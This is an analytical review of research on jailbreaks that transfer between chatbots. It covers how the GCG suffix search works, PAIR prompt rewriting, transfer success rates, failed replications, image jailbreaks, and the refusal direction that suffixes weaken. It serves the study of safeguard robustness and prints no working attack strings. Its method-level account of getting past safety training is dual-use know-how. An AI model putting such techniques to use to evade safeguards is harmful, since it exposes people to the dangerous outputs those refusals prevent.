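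The theory explains why the same kinds of attack work on several chatbots better than it predicts which prompts will transfer. Whether a prompt transfers also depends on what each model can understand and which examples its developer chose for safety training. The theory is hard to test from outside because outsiders can explain any failed prompt by supposing that the developer's examples covered it. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. *Jailbroken* remains influential. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds its experiments on mismatched generalisation. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two failure modes a "prominent hypothesis" and considers the specific reasons for failure poorly understood.

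### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), Andy Zou and colleagues showed that a computer could find transferable jailbreaks without a human writer. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for an adversarial suffix.

The search needs a number to improve. A harmful request has many possible answers, so aiming for one exact answer would be needlessly hard, and the attacker would have to start again for every new request. GCG aims only for an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request. It relies on the same tendency as the detective-novel example, that a model which has begun to comply will usually carry on. If the desired opening consists of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, x is the request and s is the suffix, the search tries to minimise

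loss = −log p(y₁, …, yₙ | x, s),

where the probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 0.1, the opening has a probability of 0.0001 and the loss is 9.2. If a better suffix raises each probability to 0.9, the opening has a probability of 0.66 and the loss falls to 0.4.

GCG improves the suffix by swapping tokens, but running the model on every possible swap would take too long. It therefore uses a gradient to estimate roughly how much each swap would reduce the loss. These estimates are often wrong for whole-token swaps, so GCG uses them only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps to measure their true loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

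An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked in much the same way but considered swaps at only one position in the text at a time, while GCG considers all positions at once. With the same amount of computation, AutoPrompt's suffixes for Meta's Llama 2 7B worked on 35% of new requests, and GCG's worked on 84%.

A suffix tuned for one request on one model might depend on an oddity of that request's wording or of that model's parameters. Zou's team therefore added up the losses over many requests and several models, and searched for one suffix that reduced the total. Exploiting an oddity of one model lowers only that model's loss, so the search favours suffixes that exploit something the models share. Liu's team had used the same reasoning in 2016 when they made images to fool four networks at once.

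The source models were two sizes of Vicuna and, in one run, two sizes of Guanaco, another family of open-weight chat models. All four are versions of Meta's LLaMA, so they were less varied than four unrelated models would be. Early in the search, success on closed models rose as the loss on the source models fell. Later, success declined while the loss stayed low, which suggests that the suffix had begun to fit peculiarities of the source models.

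### Success on each closed model

Zou and colleagues tested the suffixes on 388 requests that they had not used in the search.

| What they added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One suffix, tuned on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| One suffix, tuned on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
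| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Several suffixes in turn, counting any success | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

A single suffix worked on about a third to a half of the requests with the two GPT models, even though no one had tuned it on them. In the last row, where the rates are much higher, a request counts as broken if any of four suffixes worked, including the joined version. Even with four suffixes, the attack succeeded on only 2.1% of the requests to Claude 2, or about eight.

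The PaLM 2 results aren't comparable with the others because the researchers drew eight responses per request and counted the request as a success if any of them succeeded. If the responses were independent and every request equally easy, a success rate of about 5% per response would produce the 31.7% in the table.

Accounts of the study often leave out how many suffixes each success rate involves. Its introduction gives rates of "up to 84%" for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its overview gives 87.9% and 53.6%, neither of which matches the table. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, cited rates of over 45% for GPT-4 and Claude 1 and over 85% for GPT-3.5, but didn't mention that these came from trying several suffixes in turn. A reader who took them as single-suffix rates would overestimate transfer to GPT-3.5 by a factor of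 about two. Even the single-suffix rates need caution, since other researchers had trouble reproducing this kind of transfer in 2024.

### Readable prompts compared with suffixes

GCG's suffixes look mostly like gibberish, though some contain fragments that read like a garbled instruction to begin the reply agreeably. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, produces ordinary sentences. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, compared how well the two attacks transferred.

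After each failed prompt, the rewriting model receives the target's response and a judge's score. PAIR needs only the target's text output, so it works directly on closed models too. To measure transfer, the researchers tested the prompts that had succeeded on a source model, unchanged, on the other models.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
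| PAIR run directly on each model | 88% | 4% | 51% | 48% | 3% | 0% | 73% |
| PAIR prompts from GPT-4 | 71% | 2% | 65% | source | 2% | 0% | 44% |
| PAIR prompts from Vicuna | source | 1% | 52% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GCG suffixes from Vicuna | source | 0% | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The first row is a share of all 100 requests, while the other rows count only attacks that had worked on the source model. This probably explains why prompts that PAIR tuned on GPT-4 worked more often on GPT-3.5 (65%) than prompts it tuned on GPT-3.5 itself (51%). The requests that PAIR got past GPT-4 were presumably the easier ones.

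Prompts that PAIR developed on Vicuna transferred to GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro much better than suffixes tuned on Vicuna did. Chao and colleagues attribute this mainly to the prompts' meaning, since a persuasive story exploits something that models learn from similar training data, while a string of odd tokens may depend on the details of one model. This explanation is plausible because most of PAIR's successful prompts for Vicuna were role plays, like the prompts people were sharing online, but Chao and colleagues did not test it separately.

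Even readable prompts failed on some models. Llama 2 and both Claude models resisted nearly every prompt, including those PAIR had tuned on them directly. If a direct attack succeeds on only 4% of requests, a low transfer rate may just mean that the target is hard to break, so it doesn't show that the source and target have different weaknesses.

Chao's figures are also probably too low. Chao's team judged responses with Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to spot unsafe content. On 100 responses that three experts had labelled, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other responses. The team chose it because they preferred missing some jailbreaks to counting harmless responses as jailbreaks. Zou's team had used human judgment where necessary and counted any reasonable attempt to comply, so the two studies' results can't be compared directly.

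### Did Vicuna transfer well because it had learned from ChatGPT?

Zou and colleagues suggested that suffixes from Vicuna worked better on the GPT models than on Claude because Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT. That training made Vicuna partly a distilled copy of GPT-3.5, just as Papernot's substitute models had learned from the models they were used to attack.

Their own results only partly fit this conjecture. The suffix from Vicuna alone worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on either Claude model, as predicted, but it worked just as well on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5. Adding Guanaco raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, which a link between Vicuna and ChatGPT can't explain. The comparison covers only a few suffixes, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

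The researchers also tried source models trained on the outputs of different companies' models. Suffixes tuned on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success on a group of closed models. But if the conjecture is right, those suffixes should work especially well on Claude, and an average over several targets doesn't show whether they did.

Chao's comparison provides better evidence. Of the suffixes from Vicuna, 57% worked on GPT-3.5, but only 4% worked on GPT-4 and 4% on Gemini Pro. How easy each target is to break doesn't seem to explain this gap alone, because when PAIR attacked the models directly, it broke GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about equally often (51% and 48%) and Gemini Pro more often than either (73%). Something specific to Vicuna and GPT-3.5 seems to matter, and shared training data is an obvious candidate.

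The 4% transfer rate could have other explanations. It represents only about two of the 56 suffixes that had worked on Vicuna. The versions of GPT-4 and Gemini Pro that Chao tested also came out months after GCG, and their developers may have trained them to resist such strings. A proper test needs source models that differ only in whose outputs they were trained on, and researchers ran such tests in 2025 and 2026. The 2023 evidence makes the conjecture plausible for GPT-3.5, but distillation can't fully explain transfer, because attacks also worked on models whose outputs Vicuna wasn't trained on.

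### A new version of GPT-3.5

Shen's team repeated their tests on later versions of GPT-3.5. The 55 role-play prompts succeeded 69% of the time on the March 2023 version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November version. Without a jailbreak, all three versions answered about 41% of the questions, so the model had not become stricter in general. When the researchers put a harmless sum inside the prompts that had stopped working, the November version refused that too, much as Claude v1.3 had. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts. Small changes to the wording brought the best prompt's success rate back up from 48% to as much as 86%.

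Chao's team used the same November version. More than half of the PAIR prompts and GCG suffixes that had worked on Vicuna also worked on it, although OpenAI had apparently just blocked most well-known role-play prompts. The two studies used different requests and judges, but the gap between their results is large enough to suggest that the safeguard stopped familiar prompts but left a weakness that new ones could exploit.

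## 2024: failed replications and attacks that do not transfer

Two studies from 2024 cast doubt on the belief, held by many researchers after 2023, that an adversarial suffix tuned on one chatbot would usually work on others. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested suffixes, which they call triggers, on 13 open-weight chat models and found that transfer was inconsistent. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tuned images instead of text and found that they almost never worked on a second model.

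The two failures probably have different causes. Several of the models that resisted Meade's suffixes also resisted most suffixes tuned on them directly, so they were hard to break. Schaeffer's images broke every model they were tuned on, so something else must have stopped them from working on other models.

### Suffixes on 13 open-weight models

Meade and colleagues ran GCG, the search method from 2023, on the three groups of source models that had given Zou's team its best results: Vicuna 7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. They made three suffixes for each group. Some targets already answered a few of the 25 harmful test requests without a suffix, so the researchers reported how much each suffix raised the success rate above that level.

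Suffixes from two of the three groups had some success on MPT-7B-Chat, and those tuned only on Vicuna also worked on Guanaco 7B. OpenChat 3.5 resisted them. Transfer was poorest to the six models whose developers had used preference optimisation for safety: two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Google's Gemma and two versions of Starling. On Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one of the Starling models, the suffixes did not raise the average success rate.

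The researchers then tuned suffixes on those six models, singly and in pairs. No model or pair yielded suffixes that worked consistently on other models, and transfer failed even between the two sizes of Llama 2. But some suffixes barely worked on the models they were tuned on. The three tuned on Llama 2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by an average of 4 percentage points. Of the three tuned on both Llama 2 models, two got no harmful response from either. Each search stopped after 24 hours at most, and a longer one might have found better suffixes. Meade and colleagues therefore say that transferable suffixes are hard to find reliably, without claiming that none exist.

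The word "universal" in the paper's original title refers to success across models. Many of the suffixes did work across requests, and most of those that broke a model trained only by fine-tuning also worked on new requests from five collections. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), dropped "universal" from the title and describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable", which fits the evidence better.

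### Why the 2023 success rates were higher

Meade's team reproduced some of Zou's results, including the transfer to GPT-3.5, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Much of the difference comes from the choice of target models. Zou's suffixes had worked best on GPT-3.5 and hardly at all on Claude 2, and Llama 2 and Gemma were more like Claude 2. The GPT-4 results do conflict, because Zou's single suffixes worked on about a third of requests while Meade's team saw little transfer. OpenAI may have changed the model or its filters between the studies, but outsiders can't check.

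The judges also differed. Zou's team judged leniently, while Meade's team used Llama Guard, which Chao's team had found to miss 47% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flag 7% of other responses. At those error rates, a true success rate of 40% would be measured as about 25% (0.53 × 40% + 0.07 × 60%). Llama Guard may therefore have made Meade's rates too low, but it is unlikely to have hidden substantial transfer completely.

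Zou's rates for suffixes tuned on Vicuna also came from the better of two suffixes, while Meade's transfer rates are averages over three. Meade and colleagues showed how much this can matter when they repeated one of Zou's direct attacks, in which the suffix is tuned and tested on the same model. Both teams used phrase matching and tested on requests that had not been used to tune the suffixes.

| Model attacked directly | Zou's result | Meade's best suffix of three | Meade's average suffix |
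|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 98% | 93% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84% | 60% | 38% |

An attacker can keep only the best suffix, so the best result matters for judging risk. The average is a better estimate of what one run of the search will produce.

The choice of requests partly favoured Meade's suffixes, because Meade's main transfer tests reused the 25 requests from the search, while Zou's team tested on 388 new ones. But Meade's requests were also more varied. Zou's original list had 25 requests that mentioned bombs, and a suffix that worked on one of them might well work on the others.

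### Learning to refuse is easier than learning to resist

Meade's team compared preference optimisation and fine-tuning on examples more closely, using models built from the same pre-trained Llama 2 7B. Meta used preference optimisation to make the chat version. The researchers made three other versions with fine-tuning alone. One was trained on responses from Meta's chat version, one on ordinary instructions plus 2,000 safety examples, and one on examples that a language model had written using a few human guidelines.

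Without an attack, these three versions gave harmful responses to an average of 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of requests across five collections, and Meta's version gave none. But GCG broke all three much faster than it broke Meta's version. Suffixes from other models also transferred to several fine-tuned models, including the one that had seen 2,000 safety examples, but almost never to Meta's version. The version that learned from Meta's chat model copied its refusals almost perfectly but did not become as resistant to suffixes. A low rate of harmful responses to plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how well a model withstands attack.

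It is less clear that preference optimisation itself provides the resistance. Meta probably also used far more safety data than the researchers did. OpenAI used preference optimisation on GPT-3.5, yet suffixes do transfer to it. OpenChat 3.5 resisted them without any such safety training. However, Meade's team gave OpenChat the same long safety instructions that they placed before every conversation with Llama 2 and Starling. These may have helped, although Gemma resisted the suffixes without them.

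### Overfitting an attack to its source

An attack overfits its source model when the search exploits quirks that other models lack. In the following invented example, a suffix's effect on a model is a single number, and the model complies if that number is 2 or more.

| Suffix | Effect on every model | Extra effect on the source only | Total on the source | Total on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
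| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Both suffixes jailbreak the source model, but only A jailbreaks the target. A search run only on the source will select B, because B scores 5 there and A scores 4. Something like this may have caused the late drop in Zou's success rates on closed models. If the attacker adds a second source model on which neither suffix has an extra effect, A's total is 4 + 3 = 7 and B's is 5 + 1 = 6, so the search selects A.

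Transfer can also fail because the target is well defended. If the target complied only at 6 or more, neither suffix would work, and overfitting would not be the reason for A's failure. Attacking the target directly helps separate the two causes. If the direct attack succeeds easily where transferred attacks fail, overfitting is a likely explanation. If the direct attack also fails, the target is hard to break.

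By this test, Meade's results for Llama 2 13B provide little evidence about overfitting, because suffixes tuned on that model hardly worked on it either. Llama 2 7B is a better candidate for overfitting, since suffixes that GCG tuned on it often worked, but suffixes from other models did not.

### Images that break one model and no other

Schaeffer and colleagues studied vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In the models they tested, an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small network called a connector converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens, and the language model writes the response. They used gradients to adjust an image's pixels until the model gave harmful answers to many different requests. They used more than 40 open-weight models, including 18 they had built themselves, and had Claude 3 Opus judge whether the responses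 were both harmful and useful.

Every image jailbroke the model it was tuned on, usually quickly and whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. In this first test, no image tuned on a single model worked on another model, even when the two shared an image encoder or a language model. Because the images succeeded in direct attacks, this is a much clearer case of overfitting than the failed suffixes.

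Tuning an image on several models at once did not help either. The researchers tuned three images, each on a group of eight models, and each image jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group. In Liu's experiments with photograph classifiers, by contrast, joint tuning had improved transfer.

Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. Schaeffer's team suspected that pixels give the search too much freedom. A 512 by 512 pixel image, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, can take about 10^1,900,000 forms, compared with roughly 10^100 for a GCG suffix. A search over that many images may be able to exploit a separate peculiarity of each source model without needing a weakness they share.

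Images did transfer to some near-copies of the source model. The researchers compared four models that started with identical parameters, three of which were then trained on extra data. An image tuned on the model without the extra data scored about 87.5% on that model and between 40% and 60% on the other three, up from about 15% without the attack. Transfer weakened as the target model was trained further. An image tuned on a model after one pass through its training data scored only about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. An image also failed completely on an otherwise identical model whose connector had first been trained in a separate stage.

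Joint tuning worked well once the source models were near-copies of the target. Images tuned on eight near-copies scored close to the maximum, except against the model whose connector was trained in a separate stage. An attacker would rarely have eight near-copies of a closed product.

Other studies had reported that image jailbreaks do transfer. Schaeffer's team examined one by Niu and colleagues, who judged responses by phrase matching and gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer's team sent one of the study's published prompts to the target model without an image, the response was almost identical to the supposed jailbreak response.

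### What the source model treats as important

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that text attacks overfit because their effect depends on details of the source model. In their account, a jailbreak makes that model treat the words that reveal a harmful purpose as less important, but this effect weakens on other models.

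To measure each token's importance, the researchers followed each prompt with the unfinished sentence "This intent is", removed one token at a time, and recorded how much the model's prediction for the next token changed. In a five-word request for bomb-making instructions, the two most revealing words accounted for 58% of the total importance on Llama 2 7B. With a GCG suffix tuned on that model, their share fell to 15% and the suffix accounted for 63%. On Llama 2 13B, the same suffix accounted for only 35% and the two words for 26%, and the model refused.

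Lin's team also swapped the two halves of the suffix. Its share on the source model fell from 63% to 40%, and the model refused again. They took this as evidence that the attack is closely tied to the source model. But swapping the halves might also disable a suffix that exploited a weakness common to all models, just as it can destroy the meaning of a sentence.

Their transfer results are also evidence against overfitting as the main cause. They tuned GCG suffixes and PAIR prompts on Llama 2 7B and tried both on six other models. The table shows success rates measured by phrase matching, with the average harmfulness of the responses in brackets, on a scale from 1 to 5.

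| Target | GCG suffixes | PAIR prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4% (1.05) | 56.2% (1.52) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% (1.05) | 67.3% (2.42) |
| Vicuna 13B | 92.3% (3.23) | 79.6% (1.89) |
| Mistral's 7B model | 96.1% (3.24) | 81.8% (2.29) |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% (1.80) | 85.6% (2.16) |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 43.3% (1.53) | 72.1% (1.77) |

The suffixes did far worse on Llama 2 13B than on a model from Mistral. If they worked mainly by exploiting peculiarities of Llama 2 7B, the opposite should have happened, because the two Llama models came from the same developer and had similar training. Phrase matching probably inflates the success rates, but the harmfulness scores follow the same pattern. The simpler explanation is that Vicuna and Mistral's model are much easier to break than the Llama models.

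Lin and colleagues also designed an attack to avoid overfitting. It added no suffix, did not aim for a fixed opening to the model's response, and transferred much better than GCG. On GPT-4 its success rate was 98% by phrase matching and 64% when another model also had to judge the response harmful. The design fits their explanation, but it changed several features of the attack at once, so the result doesn't show which change improved transfer.

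### Shared inputs and private coordinates

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Schaeffer and other researchers returned to the failed image attacks. They had found that in classifiers, attacks on the input transferred but attacks on internal activations did not. They proposed that this holds for other models too, unless two models arrange their activations similarly.

Two invented models with identical outputs show the difference. The first turns an input into the internal values (3, 1) and applies the weights (2, −1), which gives a score of 6 − 1 = 5. The second stores the same values in reverse order, (1, 3), and applies the weights (−1, 2), so its score is also −1 + 6 = 5. Any change to the input affects both scores equally. But if an attacker adds 1 to the first internal value, the first model's score rises by 2 and the second model's falls by 1.

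*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* considers two models with H internal values each, where a random rotation turns one model's values into the other's. It proves that, for any H, the best internal attack on the first model has R times as much effect on the second, where R is a cosine like the one that measures gradient alignment between classifiers. R is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is about 1/√H. For H = 4,096, which is common in small language models, this is 1/64, so the attack typically loses more than 98% of its effect.

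The researchers tested this on language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that an attacker feeds directly into the model in place of tokens. Soft prompts that broke one model almost never worked on separately developed models with the same number of internal values. They did transfer consistently between 13 versions of one small Llama 3 model that differed only in later fine-tuning. The average cosine between activations was above 0.9 between these versions and below 0.05 between separately developed models. The soft prompts' success on the models they were tuned on varied widely from run to run, which makes the failures to transfer harder to interpret.

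These results also help test Schaeffer's idea about freedom. A soft prompt gives the search a lot of freedom, but attacks still transferred between the versions of Llama 3. Freedom probably makes overfitting easier, while the similarity of the two models determines how much that overfitting reduces transfer.

The researchers tuned text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models from the collection that Schaeffer's team had used, then tried them on 14 others. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0% to 100% across the targets, and tended to be higher when source and target shared a language model. Many of these models were easy to break with transferred text, so strong defences can't explain why image attacks failed on them.

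One difficulty for the hypothesis is that pixels are also a shared input, and pixel attacks do transfer between classifiers. The researchers respond that each connector translates images into its own internal code, so an image affects the language model more like a direct change to its activations than like text. Their measurements support this. No two of the models they compared had similar activations just after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and tuned the numbers that enter the language model, the attacks did transfer. Separate internal codes would also explain why a separate stage of connector training was enough to stop transfer between near-copies.

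The connector may not be the whole explanation. Rando and colleagues had found that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between Chameleon models, which process images and text together from the start and don't use a connector of this kind. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* suggests that these models also represent images differently from one another, but it did not test them.

The hypothesis explains less about Meade's results. A suffix is ordinary text, so it could have transferred between the two sizes of Llama 2, but it didn't. The proof guarantees transfer of input attacks only between models that respond identically to every input, and chat models with different safety training don't.

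### Attacks outside these tests

Meade's team tested only GCG, so their results don't apply to role-play prompts or to the readable prompts PAIR generates. In Lin's comparison, PAIR prompts had success rates between 56% and 86% on all six targets, but the low harmfulness scores suggest many of the responses were of little use. In Chao's tests, PAIR had rarely broken Llama 2. The evidence for readable prompts is therefore mixed, but it doesn't show the near-total failure of GCG on the Llama models.

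Schaeffer's team tested only images tuned by gradient search to work on many requests at once. Pictures that contain written instructions are probably a different case, because any model that can read them receives the same words. The researchers also lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches, and said a different method might produce images that transfer.

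## 2024 to 2026: how adversarial suffixes suppress refusal inside a model

Researchers can't tell from a success rate what an adversarial suffix changes inside a model, so they compared small open-weight models' activations (the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token) with and without a suffix. They found that these models produce a measurable signal before they refuse, and that successful suffixes weaken it.

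### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, isolated this signal by comparing averages. They gave a model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. They then computed

r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests).

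Real models have thousands of numbers per token, but suppose a model had only two. Harmful requests might average (5, 6) and harmless ones (2, 2), and subtracting the averages gives r = (3, 4). Each layer and each formatting token gave a slightly different r. The refusal direction is the r that the researchers found best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

A difference between averages might accompany refusal without causing it, so Arditi's team altered the activations while the models were running. They tested 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, which normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of every activation that lay along r, the models refused far fewer of these requests and gave unsafe answers. Adding r to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to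 list the health benefits of yoga, and its reply included a warning that yoga could be dangerous.

Removing the direction did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test without the direction and 79.9% with it. But Llama 2 could evidently still refuse some requests without the direction, especially when given its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. On 159 other harmful requests, the 7B model gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time with no system prompt and 22.6% of the time with the default one. For the 13B model, the figures were 61.0% and 6.9%.

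### What happens when a suffix is present

Arditi's team then studied one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave the model each of 128 harmful requests alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Just before the model replied, its activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain requests and for those with the random string. With the suffix, they pointed along it only about as strongly as they did for harmless requests.

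The suffix suppresses refusal partly by changing attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally gave most weight to the request, but when the suffix was present, they shifted that weight to the suffix. As a result, less information about the harmful request reached the point where the reply begins.

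Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that one suffix on one model is thin evidence. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) examined GCG suffixes, PAIR prompts, templates written by people, and prompts from AutoDAN, another automated search, on three models. Successful attacks of all four kinds moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction, and the alignment was much closer than chance would explain. When the researchers reset the activations' component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, most of the attacks stopped working.

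The measured shifts and the reset together suggest that readable prompts and gibberish suffixes weaken refusal in a similar way. The reset alone is not conclusive, because adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a harmless question about yoga.

### Measuring a request and a suffix

If suffixes work by weakening the refusal signal, those that weaken it most should succeed most often. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, using Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. For each of 100 harmful requests, they ran GCG, the automated search from 2023, 100 times with different random seeds. This gave 10,000 suffixes per model in the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2026.

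Let a be a model's activations for a request alone, b its activations for the same request followed by a suffix, and r its refusal direction.

- Refusal connectivity is a·r. It measures how strongly the request activates refusal before anyone adds a suffix.
- Suffix push is a·r − b·r. It measures how far the suffix moves the activations against the refusal direction.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of (b − a) − [(b − a)·r / (r·r)] r. It measures how far the suffix moves the activations at right angles to the refusal direction.

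In the earlier two-number model with r = (3, 4), suppose a harmful request gives a = (6, 7) and adding a suffix changes this to b = (4, 1). The refusal connectivity is 6 × 3 + 7 × 4 = 46 without the suffix and 4 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 16 with it, so the push is 46 − 16 = 30. The average harmless request, at (2, 2), scores 14, so the suffix brings the harmful request's score close to that of a harmless one.

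The suffix moved the activations by b − a = (−2, −6). The part of this movement along r is (−30/25) × (3, 4) = (−3.6, −4.8), which leaves (1.6, −1.2) at right angles to r. The length of that remainder, 2, is the orthogonal shift. A suffix that instead moved the activations from (6, 7) to (2, 10) would have an orthogonal shift of 5 but a push of zero, because 2 × 3 + 10 × 4 is still 46. It would change the activations a good deal without weakening the refusal signal.

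### Which suffixes succeeded

Ball's team tested each suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which came to 990,000 combinations per model. These tests measure universality, or whether a suffix works on other requests to the same model. To measure transfer between models, the team tried 9,900 combinations in each direction between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. A larger Llama model judged the responses, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

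The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the log-odds of success change when one measure rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages. The regression also accounted for some requests and suffixes generally succeeding more often than others. In the table, "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation the measures explain |
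|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within Qwen2.5 | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Within Vicuna | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Within Llama 2 | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Within Llama 3.2 | −0.18 (n.s.) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 | −1.26 | 1.34 | 0.53 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2 | −1.64 (n.s.) | −0.99 (n.s.) | 1.59 (n.s.) | 4% |

Suffixes with a larger push succeed more often in all four models. On Qwen, a typical suffix with an average push has about a 3% chance of breaking a typical request, compared with about 39% when the push is one standard deviation larger. On Llama 3.2, the chance rises only from about 0.14% to 0.41% with the same increase. Requests that activate refusal more strongly are harder to break on three of the models. The estimate for Llama 3.2 is in the same direction but isn't statistically clear.

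The role of the orthogonal shift is much less certain. In the first version of the study, from October 2025, a larger orthogonal shift was associated with more success in all four models. The final version uses far more data for Vicuna and Llama 2 and a different kind of regression, and for those two models it associates a larger shift with less success. The regression therefore gives no general reason to expect either success or failure in a case like the invented suffix with a shift of 5 and no push.

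A suffix made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another if the two requests were similar. Ball's team measured similarity with a separate model that scores how close two sentences are in meaning. A one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the odds of success by 4% to 25%, depending on the target model. Similarity in the attacked model's own activations mattered somewhat more but still explained less than 5% of the variation. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. These results fit the idea that a suffix acts mainly on refusal itself and depends little on the subject of the request.

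### Changing the push on purpose

The regressions do not prove that the push makes attacks succeed. Any attack that ends in a harmful answer must change the activations somehow, and the push might only be a sign of that change. Ball's team therefore ran two kinds of intervention, which the 2025 version describes.

One experiment used Vicuna to reword each request ten times and tested whether rewordings that activated refusal more strongly were harder to jailbreak. They were, but only slightly. The correlation between the change in refusal connectivity and the change in success rate was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

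In the other experiment, they altered the suffix search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. The best of six settings raised success from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 combinations. Favouring a larger orthogonal shift instead produced, at best, 53 successes in 2,000 combinations, compared with 29 for the ordinary search. At the strongest settings, both changes produced worse suffixes than the ordinary search.

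These results support a causal role for the push, since changing it changed the outcome. But the gains are small in absolute terms, and picking the best of six settings probably inflates them slightly. The researchers ran each intervention within a single model, so the results do not show that a larger push on a source model makes a suffix more likely to work on a target.

### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen and back

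Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen noticeably more often than suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two, and it was also much harder to break with its own suffixes. So few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 that the regression found no clear effect of any measure in that direction.

The simplest explanation is that Qwen is an easy target. When Ball's team attacked each of the four models with suffixes tuned on that same model, the attacks succeeded most often on Qwen, so suffixes from almost any model might work well on it. Alternatively, a search against a model with strong refusals may have to find suffixes with a large push, which is more than a weaker model requires. Choosing a well-defended source model could help an attacker under the second explanation, but not if only the target matters.

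Separating them requires testing suffixes from several source models on the same targets. *Snare* (2026), a study of a defence against suffixes, made suffixes on three open-weight models and found that those from Llama 3 8B transferred best to models of other designs. This suggests that the source matters too, but one good source out of three does not show that its safety training is the reason. Meade failed to get transferable suffixes from Llama 2 and Gemma, which counts against a general rule, though some of those suffixes barely worked on the model they were made on.

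### Suffixes that dominate attention

Arditi's observation about attention also held for more than one suffix. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%.

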